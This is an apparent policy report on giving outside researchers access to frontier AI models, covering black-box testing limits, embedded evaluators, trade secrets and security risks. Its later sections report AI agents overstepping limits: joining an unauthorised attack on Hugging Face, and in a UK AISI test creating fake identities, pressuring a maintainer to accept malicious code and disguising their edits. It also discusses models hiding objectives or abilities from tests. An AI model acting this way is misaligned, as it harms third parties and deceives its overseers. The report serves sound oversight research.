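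Testers can also miss a fault because their questions differ from those of real users. In an example from *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (Srivastava, 2026), developers test a self-driving car on roads with little snow, and a customer then drives it where it snows almost every day. If a tester draws questions at random from a test set in which a share ε trigger the fault, she needs about 3/ε questions for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. If one test question in 10,000 triggers the fault, she needs about 30,000 questions. With 1,000, she has a 90% chance of missing it.

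Srivastava also proves a limit on how accurately such a tester can estimate the risk in real use. Let δ be the share of real uses that trigger the fault, L the extra harm when they do, on a scale from 0 to 1, and m the number of test questions. In the worst case, the tester's average error is at least (δL/4) × (1 − ε)^m, however she analyses the results. If half of all real uses trigger a fault with the maximum harm, her worst-case average error after 1,000 questions is at least 0.11.

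This result applies to the worst possible model, and a tester who chooses her questions well can often do better. It still supports access to usage logs, which would show her what people actually ask. Srivastava presents the result partly as a reason to look inside models, but in his proof the auditor who can look inside the model may also use samples from real use, so some of her advantage could come from those samples.

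### Proving that something is absent

Passing a test shows that a model can do a task, but failure is much harder to interpret. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) states formally that behavioural tests set a minimum for what a model can do, but no maximum unless the model performs as well as it can.

Seth and Sankarapu reviewed 21 governance instruments, including the EU AI Act and California's SB-53, and argue that many call for evidence that outside testers cannot supply. In their view, tests of behaviour can measure bias or show that a model has a certain ability, but they cannot show that it has no hidden objective or never deceives, because a model that conceals an objective throughout a test produces the same results as a model that has none.

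The logic is sound, but Seth and Sankarapu accept that internals do not yet solve the problem either. They propose a trial in which a developer supplies three kinds of internal evidence and an independent verifier reproduces them in a secure enclave. One requirement is a probe that scores at least 0.95 on scenarios kept back for the test. Goyal and colleagues' lie detectors passed that mark on familiar lies but fell far below it on new ones, so the result would depend heavily on who chose the scenarios. The trial would be voluntary, and Seth and Sankarapu consider parts of it feasible today only for models of about 7 to 70 billion parameters. They say they would revise their position if trials showed that internal evidence was no better than well-designed tests of behaviour. The AuditBench results are a first sign that this could happen, though they came from different tools.

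### From small and open models to the largest closed ones

None of these experiments tested the internals of a leading commercial model. The classifiers in Goyal and colleagues' first two tasks had five inputs and 865 adjustable parameters, while the largest language model in their third task had 72 billion parameters. In AuditBench and the sandbagging game, researchers deliberately trained the hidden behaviours into the models, and accidental faults may be easier or harder to find. Both studies relied mainly on Llama 3.3 70B, which was also one of the four models in the lie test, so the studies are less independent of each other than they look.

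The benefit of full access varied considerably even among the four open models. With the largest probe and 3,000 transcripts, full access added 0.19 to the score on Mistral but only 0.07 on Gemma, because most of Gemma's lies could already be detected from its replies. These results don't show where GPT or Claude would fall. A more capable model might lie more convincingly, which would make its internals more valuable to an auditor, or it might represent its lies in ways that today's probes miss. Researchers could find out by repeating the experiments on closed models, but they would need the disputed access to do so.

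### Which questions need which access

The table below lists common research questions, the access the evidence suggests each requires, and what a researcher would still lack with only a legal safe harbor.

| Question | Access it needs | Still missing under a safe harbor |
|---|---|---|
| Does the model treat two groups differently? | Outputs, in large numbers | Money for queries and a stable version of the model |
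| Can the model do something dangerous? | Outputs, preferably without safeguards | A version without safeguards |
| How often does a known fault affect real users? | Usage logs | The logs |
| Do long conversations harm people in distress? | Usage logs and information about what happened to the users | Both |
| What in the model produces a fault? | Internals, with the ability to change them | The internals |
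| Where did the fault come from? | Training data and records of the training | Both |
| Is the company reporting the model's real answers? | Raw scores at least, and preferably hidden layers | Hidden layers, and often the scores |
| Is the model concealing an ability? | Permission to fine-tune, and perhaps internals | Either one, unless the company offers it |
| Does the model have a hidden objective? | Flexible prompting, and perhaps internals and training data | Most of these |

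A model's outputs are enough to answer many questions about discrimination and to prove that a danger exists. A researcher who does only this kind of work has more to gain from a safe harbor and a query budget than from a right to inspect the model's internals. She may still want that access later to explain what she finds, as in the Gemma experiment on race. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on models' internal mechanisms, notes that outsiders often lack the access such work requires.

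The case for giving researchers access to logs rests more on argument than on experiment. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that understanding a system's risks requires studying how different people use it and with what results. It also describes error-prone models that scored about as well on standard tests as more reliable ones. That is a good reason to want records of real use, but none of the experiments above compared auditors who had logs with auditors who did not. Goyal and colleagues suggest that their method could cover logs. Such a study would help a legislature decide whether access to logs, the most private data a company holds, is worth granting.

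To answer the questions in the lower half of the table, researchers need the company to provide something its customers do not normally get, though often less than "white-box access" implies. In the lie test, one hidden layer captured most of the benefit. Fine-tuning helped most in the sandbagging game, and the best tools in AuditBench needed only a more flexible way to enter text. A legislature could grant a right to these specific kinds of access without letting anyone take a copy of the weights.

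## Whether official and company-chosen evaluators are independent and numerous enough

Government testers and the outside evaluators whom companies invite in could, like academics, look for a hidden objective or search a company's usage logs. If these groups had enough people and could report what they found, a legal right of access for researchers would add much less.

### Government testers

The British and American governments both test models by agreement with developers, but the US spends far less. Its testing centre has $10 million a year, about an eighth of the budget of the UK's AI Security Institute, which implies a British budget of roughly $80 million, according to figures in *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News. A developer in the top tier of the proposed FRONTIER Act would have spent at least $10 billion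 on AI over three years, more than 300 times the US centre's budget for the same period.

The American centre also has a narrower remit. It concentrates on national security, while the British institute looks at effects on society as well. Neither has the legal power to demand a model, so both have some reason to stay on good terms with the companies they test.

The European Commission does have that power, and a broad remit. Its AI Office can call on the 60-member scientific panel and on experts appointed under Article 92, but panel members work on particular tasks rather than testing full-time. The Commission's enforcement powers are also only a few months old. It does not have to publish summaries of its evaluations, so outsiders may struggle to tell how many it carries out or how good they are.

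### The American centre and the White House

The US centre, part of the Commerce Department, is the clearest case of a public tester under political pressure. It was called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) until the administration adopted "super intelligence" as its term for AI. It is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

In April 2026 the centre's new director lost the job within days of starting. The next director resigned after a few months, and the head of the centre's parent institute has also been its acting director since then. The centre has stopped publishing its reports on the safety of particular AI systems, and in August members of Congress began asking why.

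Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relays a report by the news site The Information that the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House in October. They would report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. In November two former officials told the Associated Press that the centre's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Both spoke anonymously, to protect people who still worked there.

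A White House official explained the move to The Information by saying that coordination problems with the Commerce Department had shown the need to bring the centre's leaders closer to where the White House makes decisions on AI. Six months earlier, according to a senior Commerce Department official, the Commerce Secretary had invited Kratsios and Cairncross to help manage the centre. Some people think being nearer the president could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. Critics fear that officials will soften or bury findings that embarrass the AI industry.

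Nobody has produced an example of an altered finding, but one would be hard to detect because the centre no longer publishes its reports. When it did, other scientists could at least compare them with their own tests. The White House did not answer the Associated Press's specific questions about the centre, but replied that the president had set up a "Super Intelligence Force" and asked his council of science advisers for a report on risks.

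### The unpublished framework

The centre helps run a process whose rules are not public. In June 2026 an executive order called for a voluntary framework under which companies would give the government access to their most capable models up to 30 days before release. In mid-October, Conner (2026) noted in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* that the administration had still not published the framework. In early November, The Information reported that the administration was refusing to disclose information about it.

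Outsiders therefore do not know which models the framework covers or who may see the document. Conner adds that it is unclear whether the framework stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments. If it does, the British institute could lose access to American models, because its access depends on the companies' consent.

The secrecy matters more because the government has not always relied on consent. Also in June, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, then let them return on 1 July. A process that can have such consequences deserves some outside scrutiny, even if the officials running it are honest and competent.

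*Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* (Gold, 2026) reports that more than two dozen organisations from the political left and right asked the White House in September to publish the framework. A White House official told Curi (2026), in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, that companies understand what the framework requires. That may reassure companies that have to comply, but it does not help scientists judge whether the government's tests are any good.

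### Six days at OpenAI

The most revealing outside investigation of an AI company so far was done by three people the company let in, not by a government or university. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI gave access to Ajeya Cotra and Hjalmar Wijk of METR and to Ryan Greenblatt, a contractor for the AI safety group Redwood Research. They published their findings on 26 August as METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

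Despite their narrow terms (six days, seven agreed questions and redaction by OpenAI), they found out a great deal. Mowshowitz (2026), in *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, lists the main findings:

- About 1,200 agents found a message board that OpenAI had not authorised.
- About 700 of them joined the attack. Each had its own separate task and put it aside to take part.
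- The agents posted more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week.
- Many seemed to join mainly to help other agents.

OpenAI had published its own technical report on the incident. Mowshowitz, a blogger who follows the industry, thought it mostly confirmed what people already knew and contained little about the company's decisions or safety culture. Three visitors told the public more about the agents in a few days than the company had, which supports outside investigation even on poor terms.

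It also illustrates how few people were doing the work. Each investigator would have had to read almost 3,900 messages and files a day to get through everything the agents posted. The investigation was about how the agents behaved. To judge whether OpenAI's managers had taken reasonable precautions, an investigator would want internal emails, interviews with staff and much more than six days.

### The September offers

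The incident led Anthropic and OpenAI to promise outside evaluators more access and independence. In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that outside evaluators should be able to work inside his company and publish their main findings "without editorial control". On 12 September Sam Altman of OpenAI promised evaluators "employee-like access", and OpenAI soon endorsed their "editorial independence". People who work inside a company on these terms are called embedded evaluators.

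Evaluators replied with conditions. The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic open their doors, watchdogs want full access* (2026) describes a letter of 18 September from the AI Evaluator Forum, a coalition of evaluation groups. Dozens of people signed it, including the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell. They asked for:

- the same access to systems, data, tools and workplaces as the company's own assessors
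- direct access to the board and other governing bodies
- freedom to publish results
- protection from retaliation and pressure
- several evaluators at each company, with different specialities and points of view

The coalition includes METR and an institute founded by Miles Brundage, lead author of *Frontier AI Auditing*. Its members were likely to do this work themselves, so the letter was also their opening position in a negotiation.

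The letter left open who should pay. Anthropic chose the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator and agreed to pay it. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic said pooled or government funding would be better. A few days later, OpenAI published principles for outside assessors. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that one principle gives the company time to fix what an assessor finds before the assessor publishes it. This delay is sensible for a flaw that criminals could exploit, but if the assessor finds that the company ignored its own safety rules, it mostly gives the company time to prepare a response.

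### The argument over publication

In private, Anthropic and OpenAI asked for more control over evaluators than their public promises implied. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026) cites two people familiar with the talks, who said the companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. The companies feared that evaluators would reveal trade secrets or take them to a competitor. They discussed having employees watch the evaluators, and barring evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time.

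A third person told Reuters that the details a company most wants to protect can be the same ones an evaluator needs to explain a risk. For example, an evaluator might conclude that a new training method teaches a model to deceive its testers. The company may regard the method as its most valuable secret, but other scientists can't judge whether the conclusion is right without a description of the method.

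The two sources said that both companies wanted strict control until at least 5 October. One of them said that Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have progressed by 8 October. *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026) summarises the companies' replies. Anthropic said that evaluators it had worked with before choose their own methods and decide what to publish. It reserves the right to check and approve reports by firms it has not worked with, until they know its models better. OpenAI denied seeking a say over entire reports. It said it normally cuts confidential details and lets evaluators disclose when the cuts were large.

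Anthropic's policy makes some sense, since an inexperienced evaluator is more likely to misread a result or accidentally reveal a secret. But it also gives the firms with the fewest ties to Anthropic the least freedom to criticise it, because newcomers must first earn the trust of the company they are supposed to scrutinise.

Two days after the Reuters story, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had begun to receive employee-like access and would publish its results. It named Accenture and SecureBio as other evaluators and said Anthropic was in early talks with several more organisations, including Hugging Face. Anthropic looks for evaluators that understand how tests of advanced models go wrong, hold no shares in the company, and do not depend on it financially or operationally. Anthropic pays Accenture, but the firm may still meet that standard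 because it is large enough to survive losing one client.

### What OpenAI agreed to

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, named four organisations.

- **Apollo Research** will study whether models secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would notice. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six people working inside the company for four months.
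- **METR** will look for misaligned behaviour, meaning behaviour that departs from what the developer intended, in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning so far. It also plans to test the company's monitoring.
- **Transluce**, a non-profit research laboratory, will spend six weeks assessing whether OpenAI's internal tests catch behaviour such as deception and manipulation.
- **Goodfire** will examine models' internals to help monitor and debug training.

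The terms fall short of what the September letter asked for.

| Condition in the letter | Terms at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| The same access as the company's own assessors | Each organisation gets the access OpenAI has agreed for its project |
| Access to the board | Transluce can take disputes to a board committee, which will also receive its unredacted report |
| Freedom to publish | OpenAI can have confidential information removed, and Transluce cannot publish results on models used only inside the company |
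| Evaluators with different specialities | Four organisations, all working on alignment, safeguards or monitoring |

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that Transluce's access is not comparable to "employee-level" access and that OpenAI must approve the staff it sends. Transluce takes no payment, although OpenAI covers its computing costs. Transluce may ask for more access during the six-week pilot and will report publicly which requests OpenAI refused.

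The ban on publishing results about internal models is a serious restriction. A company may use a model on its own systems long before it sells the model, and some of the worst failures could happen during that period. Transluce will test at least one such model. It can report its findings to the board committee, but the public will have to wait until the model is released, which may never happen.

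*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Apollo as saying that it cannot publish what OpenAI employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how that limits its conclusions. OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact confidential evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable.

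Critics said Altman had broken his promise of employee-like access. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, complained in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with any employee OpenAI has not approved in advance. Tomek Korbak, who was the technical contact for the Hugging Face investigators until OpenAI fired him, called the promise "an awkward overpromise".

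OpenAI told NPR that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors. It also said assessors can ask to speak to employees not on the approved list. Apollo and Transluce have at least secured the right to explain publicly the restrictions on their work, so readers of their reports should be able to see where the evidence is limited.

Goodfire is the least convincing of the four as a watchdog. Its main audience is OpenAI's researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks much like contract work. He also cites a report that OpenAI considered buying the company for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. Goodfire's work may well make OpenAI's models safer, but that wouldn't tell the public whether they are safe.

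### Criticism that got through

METR's work on Anthropic is the best evidence that evaluators can publish unwelcome conclusions about a company that controls their access. METR has reviewed several of the reports Anthropic publishes on the risks its models pose.

In May, METR (2026) assessed an earlier Anthropic report's conclusion that the risk of catastrophe from AI systems automating research and development was very low. METR would probably have disagreed based on the evidence in the report. It accepted the conclusion only because of later evidence, including its own tests.

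The October review had some of the most restrictive terms. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) states that METR's reviewers saw only Anthropic's internal version of the report, and that the company could redact any part of their review or veto it. Anthropic did neither, and METR made small changes after hearing the company's comments but did not change its conclusions.

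Those conclusions were quite critical. Jurkovic and colleagues thought Anthropic was probably right that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low, but they attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities rather than to the company's safeguards or training. They called the risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of its public version, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Readers without access to those examples can't check METR's judgment on this point.

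Readers can't judge from one published review how much a veto matters in general, because they never see the reviews that a company blocks. A reviewer who knows about the veto may also soften the wording from the start. METR expected to work under different terms in future, and by November it had much deeper access. For METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic supplied a private version of its report and extensive other data. Anthropic could still redact non-public information, but METR could disclose any redactions and whether any findings depended on the missing material.

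METR agreed that the models Anthropic had in July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. According to NPR, a related METR report on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's work led some people to call for new regulation. An evaluator captured by the company would be unlikely to publish such a report, especially within weeks of receiving such generous access.

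But METR cannot do this everywhere. It is now working inside both Anthropic and OpenAI, and it also carried out the Hugging Face investigation. If companies bar evaluators from being embedded in two places at once, METR will need separate teams, and people with the right skills are already scarce. The work also concentrates on misalignment, automated research and similar dangers. None of OpenAI's four pilots is about whether a model gives Black patients worse medical advice, so other researchers would have to study that question even if the pilots' terms were perfect.

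### Friends, former colleagues and a shared outlook

Some White House officials and AI executives think existing evaluation groups are too close to the leading companies. Curi reports that one of the lead Hugging Face investigators is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who later joined the board of OpenAI's non-profit foundation. An Anthropic employee also left to work for METR. METR answers that it takes no money from frontier AI companies and that Christiano joined the board after the investigation ended. Companies and safety officials add that the field has always been small, and that people who have built these models are well placed to test them.

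Critics also object that many evaluators share an ideology, effective altruism. This movement tries to work out how to do the most good and has long treated advanced AI as a possible threat to humanity's survival. Evaluators with that background may look harder for signs that a model resists human control than for racial bias, and may interpret an ambiguous result as evidence of danger.

Friendship with a company's staff might make an evaluator too lenient, while a belief that AI could destroy humanity might make her too alarmed. METR's reviews do not clearly show either error, since METR accepted Anthropic's overall conclusions but criticised the evidence behind them. Still, the complaint about outlook is a good reason to doubt that any one community will think of all the important questions. The September letter's signatories seem to have recognised this, as they asked for evaluators with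 different perspectives.

Adding commercial firms would help only partly. Eric Syphard, who heads AI at the contractor Booz Allen, told Curi that many existing evaluations focus on performance and neglect issues such as how often a model creates software vulnerabilities. Booz Allen evaluates AI for its clients, so he has an interest in making this criticism. Large consulting firms are less likely to share METR's outlook, but they often want to sell other services to the companies they assess.

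### Academics by the same standard

University researchers have one clear advantage over embedded evaluators, which is that they can test a publicly available product without showing the company a draft. The doctors who found that ChatGPT Health gave unsafe advice in about half of its answers on clear emergencies needed no agreement with OpenAI to report it. Researchers with deeper access would keep that freedom only if the law protected it, because a company that supplies logs or model internals will want to review the findings before they are published.

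Academics seem less independent financially. Many of them need expensive computing, and AI companies give some of it away through their research programmes. A professor whose laboratory runs on a company's credits has a reason to avoid annoying the company, even if it never asks her for anything. METR refuses to take money from frontier companies, which is a stricter rule than only requiring a professor to disclose it.

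Job prospects create a similar conflict of interest. Most new AI PhDs go into the private sector, so many of the students who would do the daily work of an academic audit may soon be applying to the companies they are auditing. A tenured professor has less to fear but may still hope to place students at those companies.

Civil-society groups and academics have an incentive to exaggerate faults, just as company-funded evaluators have an incentive to keep quiet about them. A charity that campaigns against AI companies may attract more donations when it finds something alarming, and a scientific journal is more likely to publish a striking fault than a reassuring result. If several groups with different backers had access, they could catch each other's mistakes, which is hard when a company has admitted only one evaluator and can cut its report.

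A right of access would remove one source of dependence, since a company could no longer punish researchers for a critical paper by refusing their next request. Researchers could still depend on AI companies for grants, computing credits and jobs. The law could address some of this dependence by requiring applicants to declare what they and their laboratories have received from AI companies in recent years, including computing, and by barring them from studying a recent donor's models. Excluding everyone with any industry support would be too strict, because it would rule out many of the people who know most about the models. Under the narrower rule, a professor who uses OpenAI's credits could still study Anthropic's Claude, although she might have a mild reason to be harder on Anthropic than on OpenAI.

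## What wider access would risk for security, trade secrets and misuse

A professor can be entirely independent of AI companies and still have her laptop stolen. Companies have three separate worries about outsiders with deeper access. Someone could steal the model, a rival could learn how the company built it, or a criminal could use a version with weaker safeguards. How serious each worry is depends on what the outsider receives. After three workshops and consultations with 39 experts, Hurel and colleagues rated the dangers of several kinds of access, including these four:

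| What an outsider can do | Steal or copy the model | Learn how to rebuild it | Cause real-world harm with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Send queries and read the outputs | Medium | Low | Medium |
| Read the model's internals | High | Medium | Medium |
| Alter the model's internals | Medium | Not rated | High |
| See the training data | Not rated | High | Medium |

These ratings rest largely on expert judgment, and Hurel and colleagues call them indicative. Still, the table shows why "white-box access" is too broad to support or oppose as a whole. Reading a model's internals raises the risk of theft most, while altering them raises the risk of misuse most.

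### Theft of the weights

Once someone has copied a model's weights, the company cannot monitor how they use the model, filter its answers or switch it off. *AI Safety Frameworks Should Include Procedure for Model Access Decisions* (Kembery and Reed, 2024) urges particular caution about downloads because a company cannot take them back. A company can close a researcher's account in seconds, but it cannot remove copies of the weights that have spread across the internet.

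The closest precedent is from February 2023, when Meta distributed its LLaMA model to approved outside researchers. The full model, including its weights, then appeared on BitTorrent, a file-sharing network. Hurel and colleagues blame the leak on human and technical errors and inadequate protection. Meta has since published the weights of later Llama models itself, so the episode is better evidence of how easily a model can leak than of how much harm a leak causes. No theft of a leading closed model's weights seems to have become public, but this is only mildly reassuring because a company might not notice a theft or might keep quiet about it.

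If researchers hold copies of a model's weights, the risk of a leak grows with the number of people who have them. Suppose, for illustration, that each person has a 0.5% chance of leaking the weights, independently of the others. The chance of at least one leak is then 1 − 0.995²⁰, or about 9.5%, with 20 people and about 63% with 200.

Suppose that only the original 20 researchers hold the weights, and that 200 others study the model through an interface on the company's computers. To leak the weights, one of the 200, or someone who stole her login, would first have to break out of the interface. If the chance of that were 0.005% per researcher, a hundredth of the risk from each researcher who holds the weights, adding all 200 would raise the overall risk from 9.5% to only about 10.4%. The real numbers are unknown, and the researchers' risks would not be fully independent, because a single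 flaw in the interface could expose the model to all of them. But the company can test and repair one interface much more easily than it can inspect 200 laptops.

Limiting how much data can leave the interface also helps prevent theft of the weights. Suppose a model's weights fill 1,000 gigabytes and each researcher may take out 100 megabytes of results a day. A researcher who managed to disguise pieces of the weights as results would need more than 27 years to remove them all. But 200 researchers working together could do it in 50 days, so someone would still have to check what people take out.

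Customers of a closed model never hold its weights. Giving a researcher a copy would therefore create a risk that customer access does not, and a legislature has good reason to refuse it. A researcher who uses the model through an interface poses a risk closer to that of an ordinary customer, although tools that reach the model's internals give a thief more information about the model than a chat window does.

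### What a rival could learn

A rival can benefit from a model without stealing it. In distillation, a developer sends a model huge numbers of prompts and trains its own model on the answers. OpenAI said in 2025 that the Chinese company DeepSeek might have done this with OpenAI's models. According to Hurel and colleagues, the allegation was that DeepSeek had abused OpenAI's API, not that it had broken in. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026) reports that the three US agencies accused six firms based in China of running large distillation campaigns against Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok.

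A researcher who sees only a model's answers adds little to this danger, because anyone who can open an account can collect answers. Probabilities are more sensitive because they contain more information than the answer alone, which makes each query more useful for training a copy. They can also expose a model's design, and Charnock and colleagues cite work that used them to infer details such as a model's size and architecture. Companies that have stopped supplying probabilities to academics may have had a real security reason. But a researcher who can see probabilities often needs far fewer queries, so a company could supply them under a low query limit. It could also return the probabilities of only the answers she is studying, such as "see a doctor within 48 hours" and "go to the emergency department".

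Large experiments can be mistaken for distillation. Hurel and colleagues recommend that companies review query patterns and that contracts ban "distillation-style" logging of data. A filter based only on volume might have stopped the Mount Sinai study, with its 1.7 million outputs. But a person reading the prompts would have seen the same emergency cases repeated, which would be poor material for training a general-purpose rival.

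Trade secrets also include what customers never see, such as training data, training methods and the results of internal tests. Giving researchers access to these would add a real risk. In 2025 US prosecutors charged a former Google employee with economic espionage and trade-secret theft over information about the data centres where Google trains its models. Companies cannot build models without trusting insiders like him, but honest outsiders can also spread know-how. Charnock and colleagues warn that evaluators who work for several companies may unintentionally carry knowledge from one to another. A professor who consults for industry, and whose students take jobs at rival companies, could do the same.

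### When a law requires disclosure

Trade-secret law protects information that is valuable because others do not know it, provided the owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. Model weights and training methods usually qualify. However, the law forbids only wrongful ways of obtaining, using or revealing a secret, and a disclosure required by a valid statute is generally not wrongful.

Article 3 of the EU's 2016 Trade Secrets Directive treats acquiring, using or disclosing a secret as lawful to the extent that EU or national law requires or allows it. Article 1 preserves laws that make companies disclose secrets to the public or to authorities in the public interest. So a company could not use trade-secret law to sue a researcher for reading records that a statute entitled her to see, though it could sue if she published more than the statute allowed. The information would not lose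 its protection just because she had read it, since a company can still be taking reasonable steps to protect a secret if it shows it only to people who owe a duty of confidentiality. If someone publishes the secret, however, it usually loses protection permanently.

The main US statute, the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, also targets wrongful conduct, such as theft or the breach of a duty of secrecy. But companies in the United States have a constitutional argument too, because the government may not take private property for public use without paying compensation. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), a case about safety data on pesticides, the Supreme Court held that trade secrets can be property in this sense. Monsanto had a possible claim over data it had submitted while the law promised confidentiality, but not over data it submitted later, when it knew the law allowed officials to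 use and disclose them. In *Philip Morris v. Reilly* (2002), a federal appeals court struck down a Massachusetts law that could have led the state to publish the ingredients of each cigarette brand.

Neither case was about showing secrets to vetted researchers, so they are only a rough guide. They suggest that an American access law would be safer if it applied to models released after it took effect, since companies would then know the terms in advance, and if it let researchers inspect secrets but not publish them. Researchers can often work within that limit. For example, a team can report that a model's training data led it to associate Black patients with danger, without publishing the data.

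Trade-secret law protects companies less against distillation. Both the EU directive and the US act generally let people study a product they obtained lawfully, although a contract can restrict this. Companies therefore rely heavily on their terms of service. A safe harbor for researchers could leave those terms' ban on training competing models in place, because hardly any safety research depends on breaking it.

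### Misuse of a model with fewer safeguards

Companies train their models to refuse dangerous requests and add filters (classifiers) to block what the training misses. A researcher may need a version without these safeguards to find out the worst a model can do. A malicious person with the same version could ask it for help with a cyberattack. Charnock and colleagues point out that evaluators who fine-tune a model or study its filters learn where its defences fail. Their notes would be useful to a criminal even if the evaluators never misused the model.

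None of the criminals in the documented cases that Hurel and colleagues describe needed a researcher's privileges. Anthropic disclosed in August 2025 that a criminal had used its programming tool, Claude Code, to automate break-ins that may have affected at least 17 organisations, including some in healthcare and emergency services. WormGPT, a chatbot for criminals that appeared in 2023, was based on the open model GPT-J, which its creator said he had retrained on data about malware.

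Companies already give some outsiders models with weaker safeguards. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that Anthropic offers Mythos 5 only to invited members of Project Glasswing, a programme for defensive security work. Members get the model without the safety classifiers used in Fable 5, its generally available counterpart. OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber programme similarly vets security researchers before giving them more permissive models. These companies evidently believe that vetting can make the risk acceptable, at least for work they want done. If a public authority vetted an academic just as carefully, the risk of misuse would not be a good enough reason for them to refuse access.

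Each additional account is another that attackers could steal. In August 2025 Google reported that attackers had stolen access tokens, which work much like passwords, from a chatbot that companies had connected to their Salesforce customer databases. The attackers used the tokens to copy large volumes of data. An honest researcher with poor security could have her login stolen too, so an authority should check how she protects it as well as who she is.

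Much research would not need a model with weaker safeguards. A doctor who wants to know whether a chatbot gives Black patients worse advice should test it with its safeguards on, because patients use that version.

### The British test of July 2026

One of the most serious accidents in outside testing so far happened at a government body, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). In July 2026 AISI was comparing two simulated computer networks by having AI agents attack them and look for hidden data. It gave the agents internet access so that they could download tools, and it turned off the developers' cyber classifiers to measure the models' full capabilities. Both choices were standard in its cyber testing at the time.

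AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs with seven models. In ten of them, agents went beyond their task and took 19 separate actions targeting real people or organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of these, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took such actions in nine of its 43 runs, or about one in five.

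In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source software project. It looked up the project's maintainers, created fake identities and used them to press one maintainer to approve the code. When someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI has found no resulting harm. But it concedes that in several cases harm was narrowly avoided and that avoiding it depended on human vigilance.

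AISI's own mistakes contributed. In some runs, its instructions wrongly indicated to the agent that it could not succeed without going beyond the task. OpenAI (2026) notes that the instructions identified the networks the agents could attack but did not explain how they could use the open internet. AISI also had no live monitoring designed for the test. The agents began these actions on 25 July, but AISI's security team noticed only on 28 July, when data left through a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. The team stopped the tests within about an hour.

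Researchers at the institute later reran the scenario in simulation and found that the model frequently reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the simulation (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026). It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it answered that attacking would harm real people. They found similar results in models from other companies. Testers therefore cannot rely on a model to recognise where a test ends. AISI (2026) concludes that test environments must prevent harm whether or not a model behaves as expected.

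Private evaluators have had accidents too. Irregular, a company that tests models for leading AI developers, told OpenAI's models that they had no internet access, but a configuration error meant that they did. One invented target had the same name as a real domain, and a model broke into the real website. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* acknowledges that some models took "offensive security actions in the real world". Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems, all during tests built by one partner. One case occurred in January 2026, but Anthropic discovered it only in August, after its first search had missed the relevant records.

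These accidents weaken the claim that access is safe if only governments and their chosen experts have it, but they do not show that universities would do better. AISI's security team spotted the unusual traffic, which a small academic department might have missed. The ratings that Hurel and colleagues published in May cover only risks that people create or amplify, not those from a model that misbehaves by itself. A law on researcher access would have to deal with both kinds of risk.

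The danger came from tests in which capable agents had internet access and reduced safeguards. A legislature could allow such tests only in environments that an authority has approved, without putting the same burden on someone who sends X-rays to a chatbot.

### What the remedies cost

Charnock and colleagues believe companies can probably manage the risks of wider access with technical tools and practices from other industries. That seems plausible, but no single remedy resolves every objection, and each makes some research harder.

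| Remedy | Objection it mainly answers | Cost to the research |
|---|---|---|
| Secure research room | Theft and trade secrets | Travel, supervision and limited time |
| Company-hosted tools | Theft | The company controls the tools and may see the tests |
| Privacy-preserving computation | Theft and trade secrets | Slow set-up and little freedom to explore |
| Tiers of vetting | Misuse | Delay, and exclusion of people without an institution |
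| Delayed publication | Misuse of the findings | Users remain exposed to the fault |
| Penalties | All three, as a deterrent | Cautious researchers and universities stay away |

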